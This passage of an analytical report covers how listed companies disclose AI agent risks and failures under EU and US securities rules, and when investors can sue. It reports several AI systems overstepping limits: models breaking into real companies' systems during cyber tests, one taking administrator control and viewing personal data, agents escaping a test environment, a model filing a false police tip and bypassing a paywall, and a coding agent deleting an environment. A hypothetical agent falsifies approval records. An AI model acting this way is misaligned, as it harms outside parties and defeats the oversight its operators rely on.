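| Report of a serious incident | Usually the deployer or developer | The authorities and companies in the supply chain |
| Register of technology contracts under DORA | The bank or insurer | Financial supervisors |
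| List of critical technology suppliers under DORA | EU financial supervisors | The public |
| High-risk systems in the EU database | The developer | Mostly the public |
| Use of a high-risk system by a public body | The public body | Mostly the public |
| AI Office decisions on breaches of the Act | The AI Office, part of the European Commission | The public |

The EU database of AI systems will be of limited use to investors. The European Commission's *Article 49* requires developers to register most systems intended for Annex III uses, but deployers must register only if they are public bodies or act for one. Other deployers may register voluntarily, according to a recital of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. An investor could therefore find out that a company sells an agent for assigning shifts, but not that a retailer uses it. Police, migration and border systems go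 in a section closed to the public, and critical infrastructure systems go in national registers.

A developer can also conclude that its system falls under Annex III but poses too little risk to count as high-risk. It must still register the system, but since the Digital Omnibus it no longer has to publish a summary of its reasons. It must keep the full assessment and give it to the authorities if they ask.

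The AI Office must publish the names of the parties and the main content of its decisions, including any penalties. This includes decisions that close a case without finding a breach, which a company could cite in its favour. But the office mainly supervises agents built by the same company as their underlying model, and the use of those agents within that company's corporate group. If Google used a hiring agent it had built on its Gemini model, the AI Office would normally supervise that use. If a retailer bought the same agent, a national authority would supervise the retailer's use of it, and the AI Office's duty to publish would not apply.

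### What large European companies disclose

The Conference Board studied the 2023 to 2025 annual reports of companies in the S&P Europe 350, an index of large European companies. Most of the AI risks these companies described concerned cybersecurity, reputation, regulation or privacy. They most often presented AI as making cyberattacks worse, while US companies put more weight on damage to their reputation. European companies wrote more about practical regulatory duties, such as documentation and controls, and some mentioned possible fines set as a percentage of turnover.

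The study's closest example of delegation comes from telecom companies, some of which describe AI as the basis for future "autonomous" networks. The study defines these as networks that can "monitor, decide, and act" with minimal human intervention. Such networks would be level 3 or 4, but the companies were describing plans.

There is little evidence for the Conference Board's view that EU rules drove much of the rise in European disclosure, while market pressure drove the rise in the US. Disclosure rose sharply in both places after 2023, but the AI Act's first duties began only in 2025. Financial companies contributed heavily to the growth in both places, though DORA applies only in the EU. In the Conference Board's own survey of chief executives, similar shares in Europe (25.3%) and North America (24.9%) named evolving AI rules and governance requirements as a risk.

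*Decoding AI Disclosure 2025* gives more detail on governance. It covers the 50 companies in the STOXX Europe 50 index, using reports published in 2024 and 2025.

| What the company disclosed | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual uses of AI | 42 | 45 |
| Some board oversight of AI | 23 | 34 |
| A board committee responsible for AI | 9 | 15 |
| A director with AI skills | 10 | 20 |
| An AI policy or set of principles | 19 | 28 |
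| How it manages AI risks | 20 | 32 |
| Figures about AI | 13 | 34 |
| Audits of AI | 3 | 5 |

Of these companies, 68% disclosed board oversight of AI, against 54% in Wenger's count of the S&P 100, but the European study counted a company even if only one director had AI skills or the board had discussed AI just once. The share of European companies with a committee responsible for AI, a narrower measure, was 30%, slightly below the 34% implied by Wenger's figures.

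EU law may not explain much of the improvement either. Twenty of the 50 companies are British or Swiss, so their home countries' rules govern most of what they publish. Eleven companies disclosed information in nine of the study's ten categories. They included six of the 20 British and Swiss companies, a higher proportion than among the EU companies. The numbers are small, but they don't indicate that EU law alone produced the fuller reports.

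The figures that companies published don't necessarily measure their control over AI. For example, Novartis, the Swiss drug maker, reported that AI tools had generated three promising molecules, exceeding its goal of two, and this result counted towards its chief executive's bonus. Only five of the 50 companies mentioned an audit of their AI.

RELX, an information company listed in London, Amsterdam and New York, had a principle that "we create accountability through human oversight". A company could follow that principle however much it delegated to AI. GSK, the British drug maker, was more specific. The chair of its audit and risk committee told shareholders that the committee had wanted to examine the "evolving operational effectiveness" of GSK's AI council, and that in 2025 it would monitor how business units aligned their systems with an internal procedure for responsible AI. Someone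 could check these statements against the committee's minutes. Neither company's passage mentions agents.

### SAP under both sets of rules

SAP, the German business software company, has shares listed in both Frankfurt and New York. Like many foreign companies, it can file its annual report with the SEC on Form 20-F instead of a 10-K and is exempt from the SEC's proxy rules. It must still tell US investors its risk factors and how it manages cybersecurity, but Item 407's requirement that US companies describe the board's role in overseeing risk does not apply to it.

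In Europe, SAP has published a fairly full account of who is responsible for AI. FTI Consulting, Trinity College Dublin and Mason Hayes & Curran quote it as saying that "accountability for the impacts of AI rests with the Executive Board". A committee of executives oversees its AI ethics policy, and the managers of each line of business must set up processes to comply with it. The original EU sustainability standards require companies to name the most senior level accountable for each policy they report, which no SEC rule does, and SAP's text appears to address that requirement.

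Salesforce, which competes with SAP, described in its 10-K what its software enforces, such as permissions and logs, but on ethics it only aspired to create a framework. If an agent went wrong, SAP's text would be more useful for finding the responsible executives, and Salesforce's for testing whether the controls had worked. One pair of companies can't show how much of this difference comes from the law.

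SAP says one of the committee's duties is to inform the executive board, and the supervisory board that oversees it, about AI ethics "upon request". If neither board asked about a particular agent, the committee could do what SAP describes without telling them about it.

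## Do filings report it when an agent fails?

UK annual reports almost never mention an agent's failure. Jaworski and Sutton used a classifier with a "harm" label for incidents that AI had already caused. It applied the label to nine passages in seven of 9,821 reports. The researchers read all nine and found that only five, in four reports, described a real incident.

Four reports in 9,821 is about one in 2,500. They may come from fewer than four companies, because the collection sometimes contains the same annual report in two formats. The label also covers every kind of AI, so the four reports may not involve any agents.

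The researchers checked every passage labeled as harm by hand because the model had done badly on this label in testing. It had marked 40 of 474 test passages as harm, and all 40 were wrong. In the final run, it applied the label to only nine of 24,189 passages. That is oddly few, so the final run was probably stricter, in which case it may also have missed real incidents. The test can't show how many, because its passages contained no real incidents. Reading the nine passages removed the false alarms but couldn't recover incidents the model had missed. And if a company blamed "a processing error" for wrong payments without mentioning AI, the keyword filter would have dropped the passage before the model saw it.

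Jaworski and Sutton conclude that the count reflects where companies report incidents and is weak evidence of how often incidents happen. They recommend looking at enforcement records, incident databases and court filings instead.

### What could force a company to report a failure

In the US, the most direct duty is Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which the SEC created in its 2023 cybersecurity rule. It applies to material cybersecurity incidents and works like this:

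1. The company discovers an incident.
2. It decides "without unreasonable delay" whether the incident is material.
3. If so, it has four business days from that decision to file an 8-K describing the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its material effects.
4. If it didn't yet know some of this, it amends the 8-K later.

The four days start when the company decides the incident is material, not when it happens. If the company decides the incident is immaterial, the deadline never applies. The US attorney general can also delay a filing that would endanger national security or public safety.

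Many agent failures fall outside Item 1.05. As under Item 106, an agent that pays the wrong supplier by mistake probably hasn't caused a cybersecurity incident. The definition also covers only events that endanger systems the company owns or uses, or the information on them. If a retailer's agent breaks into a listed supplier's server, the supplier would have to consider filing an 8-K. The retailer might not have to, because its own systems may be safe.

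Other 8-K items could apply to the consequences of a failure:

- **Item 4.02** applies when investors should no longer rely on past financial statements, for example because an agent had recorded fake purchases for a year.
- **Item 2.06** covers material write-downs, such as the cost of an agent system that the company has to abandon.
- **Item 1.02** applies if a major contract ends early, perhaps because an agent leaked the customer's data.
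- **Item 8.01** is the voluntary "other events" item. In 2024 an SEC official encouraged companies to use it for cyber incidents that they consider immaterial or haven't yet assessed.

None of these items requires a company to say whether an AI agent was involved. The company with the fake purchases might well satisfy Item 4.02 by blaming "errors in the processing of supplier invoices."

The 10-Q is the other routine filing in which a company might report an agent's failure. Companies must use it to report material new legal proceedings and any material changes to their risk factors since the last 10-K. These updates can be short. In Alphabet's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026) for the second quarter, legal proceedings and risk factors together take up about three pages.

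### Why a costly failure can lawfully go unreported

Google's cloud business had revenue of $24.77 billion in its latest quarter, according to *Google Says Gemini Hacked 3 Companies on Its Own* (Terzo, 2026). If an agent's mistake cost that division $100 million, the loss would be 0.4% of its revenue for the quarter. Alphabet could reasonably leave the loss out of its filings, but a software company with annual revenue of $150 million would almost certainly have to report a loss of the same size.

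A company must consider whether an incident could drive away customers or bring in regulators, as well as the size of the loss, so even a small loss can be material. The company makes that judgement itself, usually in private, and doesn't have to publish a list of the incidents it considered immaterial. Outsiders can challenge the judgement only if they learn of the incident some other way.

### Google's Gemini incidents

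In May 2026, Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test run by Irregular, an outside firm that evaluates AI models. Sabin reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) that the intended target was a fictional company, but it shared its name with a real one, and the model had internet access it shouldn't have had. Gemini stopped when it detected that the systems belonged to real companies.

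Google notified the three companies and said they had suffered no damage, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Kerns adds in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026) that the model reportedly took no information.

The public learned about this much later than Google did:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Gemini enters the three companies' systems |
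| Late July | Alphabet publishes its second-quarter 10-Q; Irregular notifies the AI companies |
| Mid-September | The Wall Street Journal reports the incidents |
| 18 September | Google confirms them |
| By 29 October | Alphabet publishes its third-quarter 10-Q |
| 3 November | Fortune reports that Alphabet has warned of agents acting outside their intended scope in tests |

Google had known about the incidents for about seven weeks when it confirmed them. It had concluded that they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). On the facts Google gave, that conclusion was probably right under Item 1.05, because the test endangered other companies' systems rather than Alphabet's.

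We can't tell from the share price whether investors cared. Terzo reports that on 23 September Alphabet's shares were down 3.8% on the week, or roughly $160 billion for a company worth about $4.1 trillion. But Alphabet's shares can move that much in a week for many reasons, and they were still up 34% over the year.

The earliest filing that seems to refer to the incidents is one Herrera describes, in which Alphabet told investors that it had observed unexpected behaviour while testing models. It may be the third-quarter 10-Q, whose advertising figures Rijo (2026) reported in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. Herrera doesn't connect the warning to the three companies, and the words he quotes are too general to show whether there is a connection. An investor who read only those words would not learn that outsiders were affected, how many, or when.

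Google told the press that it did not consider the episode an instance of misalignment. Journalists also got the facts of what happened, but the filing warned investors about a possible catastrophe and included hardly any of those facts.

### The test incidents in Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC, as companies planning to go public often do. In July it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. *谷歌首席科学家警告* ("Google's chief scientist warns"), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (Liu, 2026), reports that Anthropic discovered this by reviewing records of earlier tests. The public version of the registration statement followed on 26 October, so in this case too a filing was not the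 first public source.

Anthropic's filing contained much more detail than Alphabet's warning. Almazora (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* that four models reached real systems in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, after an error in tests with an outside partner. An early version of one model took administrator control of another organisation's system, changed its settings and viewed one person's personal data. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected and had found no evidence that the models coordinated.

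The July announcement had already disclosed some of these failures, so Almazora's description of them as "previously undisclosed" is at least partly wrong. The announcement referred to three organisations and the registration statement refers to four models, so the filing might include an extra incident or might count the same incidents differently.

Anthropic's general wording about the incidents is also fairly direct. The company says its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

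Anthropic's response may matter more to investors than the damage. Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity tests that it normally runs before releasing a model, and paused some of its riskier training environments. If it can't finish testing a model, it may have to delay the release. The organisation whose system Claude took over presumably cares more about the intrusion.

Anthropic disclosed two other incidents separately in October. On 10 October, it disclosed that on 18 July a Claude model in a test had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Liu reports that the test instructions restricted some actions but didn't forbid submitting forms, and that the police website's spam filter caught the tip. On 25 October, the day before the registration statement came out, Anthropic said that Claude had got around a paywall and collected aggregate voter counts for the state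 of Georgia without a person's authorisation. The counts were publicly available.

The false tip probably wasn't material by itself, because it cost Anthropic almost nothing. The sentence about circumvented safeguards doesn't clearly cover it either, since the model doesn't seem to have broken a rule. But if the filter had missed the tip, detectives might have wasted days on it or questioned an innocent person.

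### Two failures at companies using AI in their own operations

Amazon develops AI, but in this case it was also the deployer. In mid-December 2025, a tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending went down for 13 hours in part of China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to the system, and that the agent had decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed an employee's badly configured access permissions and said the same thing could have happened with any other tool.

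Amazon had filed its 10-K for 2025 about two weeks before the article appeared. For years it has told investors in its annual reports that it experiences "occasional system interruptions and delays". That description covers the December outage and would also cover one caused by a person typing the wrong command, so Amazon didn't need new wording for the agent.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which is listed in Sydney, announced in July 2025 that it was cutting 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot to answer calls. The staff union objected that calls were increasing and that team leaders were having to answer phones. On 21 August the bank apologised, let the workers keep their jobs, and admitted it had been wrong to consider the roles redundant.

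The voice bot counts as an agent only if it could do more for callers than talk to them. Managers caused the harm by relying on it too much. The bank published its annual report on 13 August, eight days before the reversal, so the next one was a year away. The 45 jobs would be about 0.1% of its workforce, too few by themselves to require a mention in that next report.

| Case | Date | Harm | First public source | Nearest wording in a filing |
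|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini tests (Alphabet) | May 2026 | Access to three companies' systems; no damage, according to Google | The Wall Street Journal, September 2026 | Agents acted outside their intended scope in tests |
| Claude tests (Anthropic) | Disclosed from July 2026 | Access to outside systems; one person's data viewed | Anthropic's announcement, July 2026 | Detailed account in the registration statement |
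| False police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July 2026 | None in practice; a spam filter caught it | Anthropic's disclosure, 10 October 2026 | General warnings about harmful actions |
| Kiro outage (Amazon) | December 2025 | One tool down for 13 hours | The Financial Times, February 2026 | "Occasional system interruptions and delays" |
| Voice bot (Commonwealth Bank) | July–August 2025 | 45 workers wrongly told their jobs would go | The union and the bank | The 2025 annual report preceded the reversal |

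### Incidents at companies that don't file

In July, OpenAI disclosed the best-known agent incident of 2026. Its agents had broken out of an internal cybersecurity test and into some of Hugging Face's systems, where they reached a limited amount of private data. Neither company is listed, so neither files a 10-K or an 8-K. A listed company that owns part of OpenAI would have to report the attack only if it was material to that company's own shareholders.

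This leaves a large gap. Liu's article of 15 October describes five incidents: the Hugging Face attack, the three Anthropic announced in July, and the police tip. All five happened at companies that had no public SEC filings at the time. With Google's three and the Georgia voter counts included, six of the nine incidents were at unlisted companies. That share is only a rough guide, because these are the incidents that made the news. Sabin mentions similar cases involving models from Meta, which is listed, but doesn't say how many there were.

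In this group, a stock market listing didn't make companies quicker to disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic announced incidents in July, while Google confirmed its own in September after a newspaper found out. Sabin describes Google as one of the only AI labs that hadn't yet disclosed such a breach. With voluntary announcements, though, the company chooses what to include and can stop making them at any time.

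Regulators can also request information from unlisted companies. According to Liu, the EU's AI Office has sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the incidents in their tests.

### Why the filings are so quiet

The simplest explanation for why 8-Ks about agents are so hard to find is that few agent failures have been material. The known cases mostly support this. Google reported no damage, the spam filter stopped the false tip, and Amazon's outage affected one tool in part of one country. Demis Hassabis, Google's chief scientist, said in October that this year's attacks were early warnings and had not yet had major consequences because AI wasn't powerful enough. He works for one of the companies involved, but his description fits the public record.

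It explains the UK result less well. Annual reports contain many facts that companies didn't have to include, and hundreds of companies chose to warn about AI in them. If AI had caused even minor trouble at many of these companies, one might expect to find it mentioned in more than four reports.

Some agent failures probably do appear in filings under other names, such as an outage, a write-down, a rise in costs or a weakness in internal control. The companies' own explanations make this more likely. Irregular attributed the Gemini incidents to human error, Amazon blamed access permissions, and Commonwealth Bank said it had misjudged how many staff it needed. Each of them may be right, because people decided what the software could reach and how far to rely on it. But a study that counts only harm "caused by AI" will miss every case in which the company blames a person. This seems the most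 likely reason the count is as low as four, although nobody has tested it. SEC staff could do so fairly easily by asking a sample of companies that reported outages or payment errors whether an agent was involved.

Under-reporting is harder to judge. Newspapers published the Google and Amazon stories before the companies did, so large listed companies don't volunteer everything they know, but that isn't evidence that they broke a rule. If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic plays down the danger of AI in its registration statement, that would be a subtler kind of under-reporting. However, the same document describes the intrusions in more detail than the law clearly required.

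Companies may also fail to report incidents because they don't know about them. Anthropic found its July cases only when it searched old records. Google learned about Gemini's behaviour from its contractor about two months later. If developers with large security teams can miss an intrusion for that long, a retailer that rents an agent and keeps few logs might never notice one. Its annual report would then look the same as that of a company whose agents had worked perfectly.

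A new UK rule may reveal some of these failures. For financial years that began on or after 1 January 2026, boards that apply the UK Corporate Governance Code must declare whether their material internal controls have worked effectively. Jaworski and Sutton think this could lead to more concrete statements about controls over AI. If a company's agent had paid fake invoices for months, the company would have to decide whether its payment limits were a material control and, if so, whether they had worked effectively. The rule doesn't apply to companies on AIM, the market for smaller companies.

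## Can investors sue over what a filing said about AI agents?

Investors can sue a listed company if they lost money because it made a false or misleading statement about its AI agents. A company that said nothing about them is much safer, even if its agents fail badly. No investor seems to have sued yet over an agent's own unauthorised actions, but courts have ruled on enough other AI suits to show which statements are risky.

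### What investors have to prove

Most of these suits rely on Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general anti-fraud rule. Atleson, Walker and Forni (2026), in *AI Claims and Disclosures*, a presentation by lawyers at DLA Piper, set out what investors must prove:

1. **Falsity.** The company made an untrue statement, or left out a fact that readers needed in order not to be misled by what it did say.
2. **Materiality.** The fact was important enough to investors to pass the "total mix" test.
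3. **Scienter.** The people responsible intended to deceive investors or were reckless about the truth.
4. **Connection with a trade.** Almost any public statement by a listed company meets this test.
5. **Reliance.** The investor relied on the statement. In class actions, courts usually presume this for widely traded shares, because the price reflects what the company has said in public.
6. **Loss.** The investor lost money because of the falsehood.

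The SEC can also sue under the rule, and it doesn't have to prove the last two.

Scienter, meaning intent or recklessness, is often the hardest element. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, a complaint must give specific facts that strongly suggest it. Investors normally have to do this without the company's internal documents, because the Act stops them from demanding those documents while a judge considers whether to dismiss the case. An agent's logs would be the best evidence of what it did, but investors normally can't get them in time to use them in the complaint.

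Investors who sue rely on news reports and former employees. One suit accused GigaCloud, an online marketplace, of claiming to use "complex AI software" when it relied on manual calculations. According to Law360's *3 Trends From AI-Related Securities Class Action Dismissals* (2025), an article by lawyers at Alston & Bird, the court let that claim proceed largely because IT and supply chain staff supported it. If an agent has replaced most of a department, fewer people can describe what happened there.

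Investors have an easier task under Section 11, which covers registration statements. They don't have to prove scienter and usually don't have to prove reliance, and the company can't defend itself by showing that it acted in good faith. It can reduce the damages by proving that something else made the shares fall. But investors must show that their shares came from that offering, which is difficult once old and new shares trade together.

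Investors sued Opendoor, which buys and resells homes, over its statement that its pricing algorithm could "dynamically adjust to leading market indicators". Former employees said the algorithm was never accurate and that the company told its pricing analysts to ignore it. Atleson and colleagues report that the court found no adequate allegation of scienter (intent to deceive, or recklessness). The claim went ahead anyway because the statement was in the documents for Opendoor's stock market debut, and the case later settled.

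### Vague optimism and forecasts

Courts dismiss claims over "puffery", meaning statements so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on them. "We are committed to the responsible use of AI agents" would probably count. Investors usually can't sue successfully over a statement that is too general for an auditor to test.

The 1995 Act also created a safe harbour for forecasts. It protects a forward-looking statement in either of two situations:

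- The company identified the statement as forward-looking and added meaningful warnings about what could make the result different.
- The investors can't prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false.

A company's warnings about AI have to be specific. *The Impact of AI on Corporate Risk Reporting* (Pomerantz Monitor, 2026), published by a law firm that represents investors, argues that courts may ignore broad statements about the dangers of AI as boilerplate.

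The safe harbour for forward-looking statements doesn't cover statements about the present. "An employee approves every large order" describes how a company works now, so listing "commitments" among the words that signal forward-looking statements, as Salesforce does, wouldn't protect it. The safe harbour also excludes initial public offerings, so Anthropic can't use it for the forecasts in its prospectus, although courts may still take clear warnings into account.

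Investors sued Tesla, claiming that it had exaggerated what its self-driving technology could do and when it would be ready. The suit failed partly because the court found many of the statements to be forward-looking, puffery or accompanied by adequate warnings, according to the Daily Journal.

### Silence and half-truths

In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court decided whether investors can sue under Rule 10b-5 when a company simply leaves out something that SEC rules required it to disclose. A Macquarie subsidiary stored heavy fuel oil. A new international limit on sulphur in ships' fuel threatened demand for that oil, and Macquarie didn't discuss the limit in its filings. When customers left and the share price fell, Moab, an investment firm, sued, arguing that Item 303 had required Macquarie to disclose the threat as a known trend.

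The Court ruled unanimously that, under the part of the rule that bars misleading statements, investors must point to a statement that the missing fact made misleading, so a "pure omission" is not enough. The Court compared a child who doesn't tell his parents he ate a whole cake, which is a pure omission, with one who tells them he had dessert, which is a half-truth.

If a company's filings don't mention its AI agents, investors will find it hard to sue over the omission under Rule 10b-5, even if an SEC rule required the company to disclose them. The SEC can still enforce its own rules. Section 11 differs from Rule 10b-5 because it expressly covers the omission of facts that a registration statement should have included.

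However, large companies can't easily stay silent about everything that agents affect, because they have to explain their results, and an explanation that leaves out an important cause can be a half-truth. CVS Health, which owns pharmacies and the insurer Aetna, is being sued over an alleged omission of this kind. Several pension funds allege that between 2022 and 2024 it secretly used algorithms to reject expensive requests for care after a hospital stay, according to *Louisiana Sheriffs Pension and Relief Fund v. CVS Health Corporation, et al*, a page by BLB&G, a law firm that represents them. CVS meanwhile gave investors other reasons for its success, such as its "strong underlying performance".

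On 27 August 2026, Judge Margaret Garnett dismissed part of the investors' case against CVS and let the rest proceed. BFA (2026), another firm that represents investors in the case, quotes her as writing that prior authorisations and AI programs had produced "a whopping $1.1 billion in savings". But CVS had named other factors as the main drivers. The remaining claims rest on "actionable half-truths", according to Law360's *CVS Must Face Investor Claims Over AI Use Omissions*. Garnett refused to reconsider in October, and the two sides have until June 2027 to gather evidence. None of the allegations has been proved.

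It isn't clear that CVS's software counts as an agent. If it rejected requests without a person's approval, it was at level 3 or 4 on the scale of delegation, and if it only flagged them for staff, it was at level 1. Either way, the ruling matters for companies that use agents, because the omitted fact was how the company used AI in its own operations. A retailer that credited a good year to "disciplined buying" when an agent had done most of the buying could face a similar claim.

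### Risks that have already happened

A company can also tell a half-truth in its risk factors by warning that something "may" happen when it already has. The leading cases come from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states.

In March 2018 Google discovered a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had exposed users' private data for about three years. Alphabet's next two quarterly reports told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. The Wall Street Journal revealed the flaw that October, and the shares fell. In 2021 an appeals court revived the investors' dismissed lawsuit, reasoning that warning about a risk only as a future possibility can mislead investors if it has already happened. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

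In 2023 the Ninth Circuit went further in the Facebook case. Facebook had warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data, although it already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. Facebook argued that the warning was about harm to its business, which hadn't happened yet. The court rejected that argument because the misuse had already occurred. Greaves (2025) writes in *Their capital at risk* that the court found Facebook had given a false impression of its exposure.

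The Supreme Court heard arguments in Facebook's appeal in November 2024 but dismissed the case later that month without deciding it. The Ninth Circuit's ruling therefore still binds courts in that circuit, which includes California, but not courts elsewhere. In an unpublished 2015 decision about Yum! Brands, the Sixth Circuit was much friendlier to companies, treating warnings as statements about the future that give investors no information about the present. Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Salesforce and Anthropic are all headquartered in California, so the Ninth Circuit's stricter approach matters most for the companies that write most about agents.

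Some companies have become more careful about tenses when they describe AI risks. Greaves compared successive 10-Ks and found that Salesforce had changed "may use" to "are using" in a warning about attackers' use of AI. Intel made a similar change. Alphabet's recent statement that agents *had* acted outside their intended scope in tests fits this pattern, and the $350 million settlement gave its lawyers a good reason to report the event.

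A filing can warn that AI agents "may" make mistakes without misleading investors, even if some mistakes have already happened. If an agent once sent a customer a $20 refund by mistake, a reasonable investor wouldn't care. The harder cases are small incidents that reveal a large weakness, such as when an agent gets around a spending limit but spends only $200.

### The retailer and the $40 million of coats

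Take an invented retailer, smaller than the one in the earlier examples. It has $1 billion in annual revenue, $50 million in annual profit and 20 million shares trading at $30. An AI agent orders its stock, and under the company's purchasing policy an employee must approve any order above $100,000. The following then happens:

1. **January.** An operations manager switches off the approval step for regular suppliers, because it delays restocking. The policy stays the same.
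2. **March.** The retailer files its 10-K.
3. **June.** The agent mistakes a cold week for a trend and orders $40 million of winter coats from a regular supplier. Nobody approves the orders.
4. **August.** The retailer announces what happened and expects to lose $25 million on the coats. The shares fall to $24, which reduces the company's market value by $120 million.

Whether investors can recover anything depends heavily on what the retailer wrote in March. Here are three versions:

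- **Silent.** The 10-K doesn't mention the agent or who approves orders.
- **Generic warning.** "AI systems that we use may make errors, which could harm our results."
- **Specific promise.** "An employee approves every purchase order above $100,000."

| Element | Silent | Generic warning | Specific promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsity | None; this is a pure omission | None, unless a serious error had already happened | Yes; the approval step had been off since January |
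| Materiality | The missing fact matters, but that isn't enough | Doubtful; the sentence tells investors very little | Likely, because one bad order could cost half a year's profit |
| Scienter | Knowledge of the change doesn't make silence fraudulent | Executives must have known of an earlier error | Executives must have known, or recklessly ignored, that the step was off |
| Reliance | No statement to rely on | Courts would usually presume it | Courts would usually presume it |
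| Loss | $6 a share, but no falsehood caused it | $6 a share; hard to link to the warning | $6 a share, at least partly linked to the promise |
| Likely result | Dismissed | Probably dismissed | The strongest claim, if investors can show scienter |

A generic warning that an AI agent "may" make errors is riskier for the company if, before the filing, the agent had already placed, say, $5 million of unauthorised orders and the chief financial officer knew. Investors in California could then argue that "may" was misleading, as they did against Alphabet and Facebook.

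With the specific promise, the retailer would probably dispute scienter. If only the operations manager knew about the change, the executives who signed the 10-K may have believed what it said. Investors sued the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike after a faulty software update in 2024 crashed millions of customers' computers. In January 2026 a Texas judge found that they had adequately alleged that two statements were false or misleading, but dismissed the case because they hadn't shown a strong inference of scienter, according to A&O Shearman's *Western District Of Texas Dismisses Putative Securities Class Action Against Cybersecurity Company*.

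The result could change if the retailer's finance chief had received a monthly report showing hundreds of large orders without approval. Signing the 10-K after reading that report, or after choosing not to open it, would look much more like recklessness.

A fraud claim is weaker if the agent hid what it did, as Apple warned that agents might. If the retailer's agent had entered false approvals in the order records, executives who checked those records would have had an honest reason to think the control worked. Investors would then struggle to prove scienter, however badly the agent had behaved. It is an open question whether a court would ever treat what the agent "knew" as the company's knowledge.

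In a prospectus, the same promise could expose the retailer to liability even if its executives were honest. Saying nothing about the agent would also be riskier, because investors could argue that SEC rules required the prospectus to describe a material risk from it.

Both sides would then argue about the size of the loss. The retailer would say that the shares fell because of a $25 million problem and would have fallen whatever the 10-K said. Investors would answer that the company's value fell by $120 million, and that much of the other $95 million reflects the discovery that nobody was checking the agent, which the promise had concealed.

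The specific promise is only a problem if it was false when the retailer made it. If the approval step was working in March and the agent found a way around it in June, the 10-K was accurate and the claim should fail. If the manager had switched the step off in April, the answer would depend partly on the court. Atleson and colleagues explain that a company must correct a statement that was wrong from the start, but that courts disagree about whether it must update one that was true when made. This disagreement matters for AI agents because a manager can change an agent's settings in a minute, while the 10-K stays in circulation for a year.

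### What this does to the incentive to be specific

The three versions describe the same company, agent and coats. Only the one in which the company told investors who was supposed to approve the orders is likely to lead to a successful suit. A cautious lawyer would delete the sentence about approval or change it to "our processes are designed to provide appropriate oversight of purchasing". Salesforce's filing contains several phrases like that.

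Detailed warnings are safer than detailed promises, but Bundschuh and Fassbach argue that such warnings make it harder for executives to deny scienter later, because the company has shown that it understood the problem. That is plausible, but executives can know that agents in general can exceed their permissions without knowing that a particular approval step is off.

Companies have won cases because their filings accurately described who does the work, which weakens the argument for keeping filings vague. Opendoor, for example, had disclosed that its pricing team reviewed and finalised each offer. When investors complained that people were setting its "machine learning" prices, the court said a reasonable reader would have known that.

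General Motors faced a similar lawsuit over Cruise, its robotaxi business. Investors objected to the description of the cars as "fully driverless", since remote staff sometimes assisted them. The court dismissed that part because the companies had consistently explained the term and disclosed the remote operators. It let investors pursue a claim over the chief executive's remark that the cars ran with "the human out of the loop", which they could take to mean that no person was involved.

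These companies, like Presto, were accused of using more human labour than they had admitted. Investors suing over an agent would probably allege the opposite, that people did less checking than the company had said. The same reasoning should apply. The invented retailer could have written: "Employees approve purchase orders above $100,000, except repeat orders to regular suppliers, which an AI agent places without approval." That sentence is as specific as the promise, and it would have been true in March. It would also have told investors about the gap before the agent ordered the coats.

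To write it safely, the retailer would need someone to check the agent's settings before every filing, and many companies may not think that is worth the trouble. The SEC's idea of a safe harbour for leaving out generic risks wouldn't change this much, because companies could omit those risks more safely but false promises would be as risky as they are now.

### The suits so far

Researchers agree that investors are filing more suits about AI, but they count the suits differently. The table combines counts from Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026), CRA's *AI-related securities litigation* (2026), and Shah, Riper and Nasta's *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025* (2026). All three come from consultancies that work on such cases.

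| Source | Period | AI-related suits | Closest category to delegated work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornerstone Research | 2025 | 16 | 1 solely about a company's use of AI |
| Cornerstone Research | January–June 2026 | 15 | 3 about a company's use of AI, one of which also concerned AI development |
| CRA | 2021 to March 2026 | 87 | 1 about undisclosed use of AI (CVS) |
| Shah and colleagues | 2020–2025 | 51 | 6 about AI that failed to work as intended |

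CRA counts 21 suits for 2025, five more than Cornerstone, probably because CRA includes any suit with at least one allegation that fits its list of AI categories.

Most of the suits are about money that AI was supposed to bring in. In CRA's data, 67 of the 87 concern demand for AI products, the company's ability to sell them, or the results they were meant to produce. Another 37 allege that the company exaggerated what its AI could do, 25 that it hid failures or limitations, and 24 that it failed to disclose risks properly. (Many suits appear in several categories.)

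The recent suits against large technology companies follow this pattern. In June 2026 a shareholder sued Microsoft in a complaint that covers its AI spending and weak sales of its Copilot assistant, according to The D&O Diary. Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Gemini 3.5 Pro Lawsuit Alleges Misleading Timing* (2026) reports that another shareholder sued Alphabet in October, alleging that the company had promised the Gemini 3.5 Pro model for June while hiding disappointing training results. The main allegations against Alphabet concern a launch date, not Gemini's intrusions during testing.

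The D&O Diary's *AI-Related Securities Litigation Continues to Evolve* (2026) describes a newer type of claim. Investors suing the sales data company ZoomInfo accept that its AI products exist, but say it failed to disclose that AI was also undermining its older business, as customers built their own sales tools. A company could face this kind of claim because of its customers' agents, even if it had none of its own.

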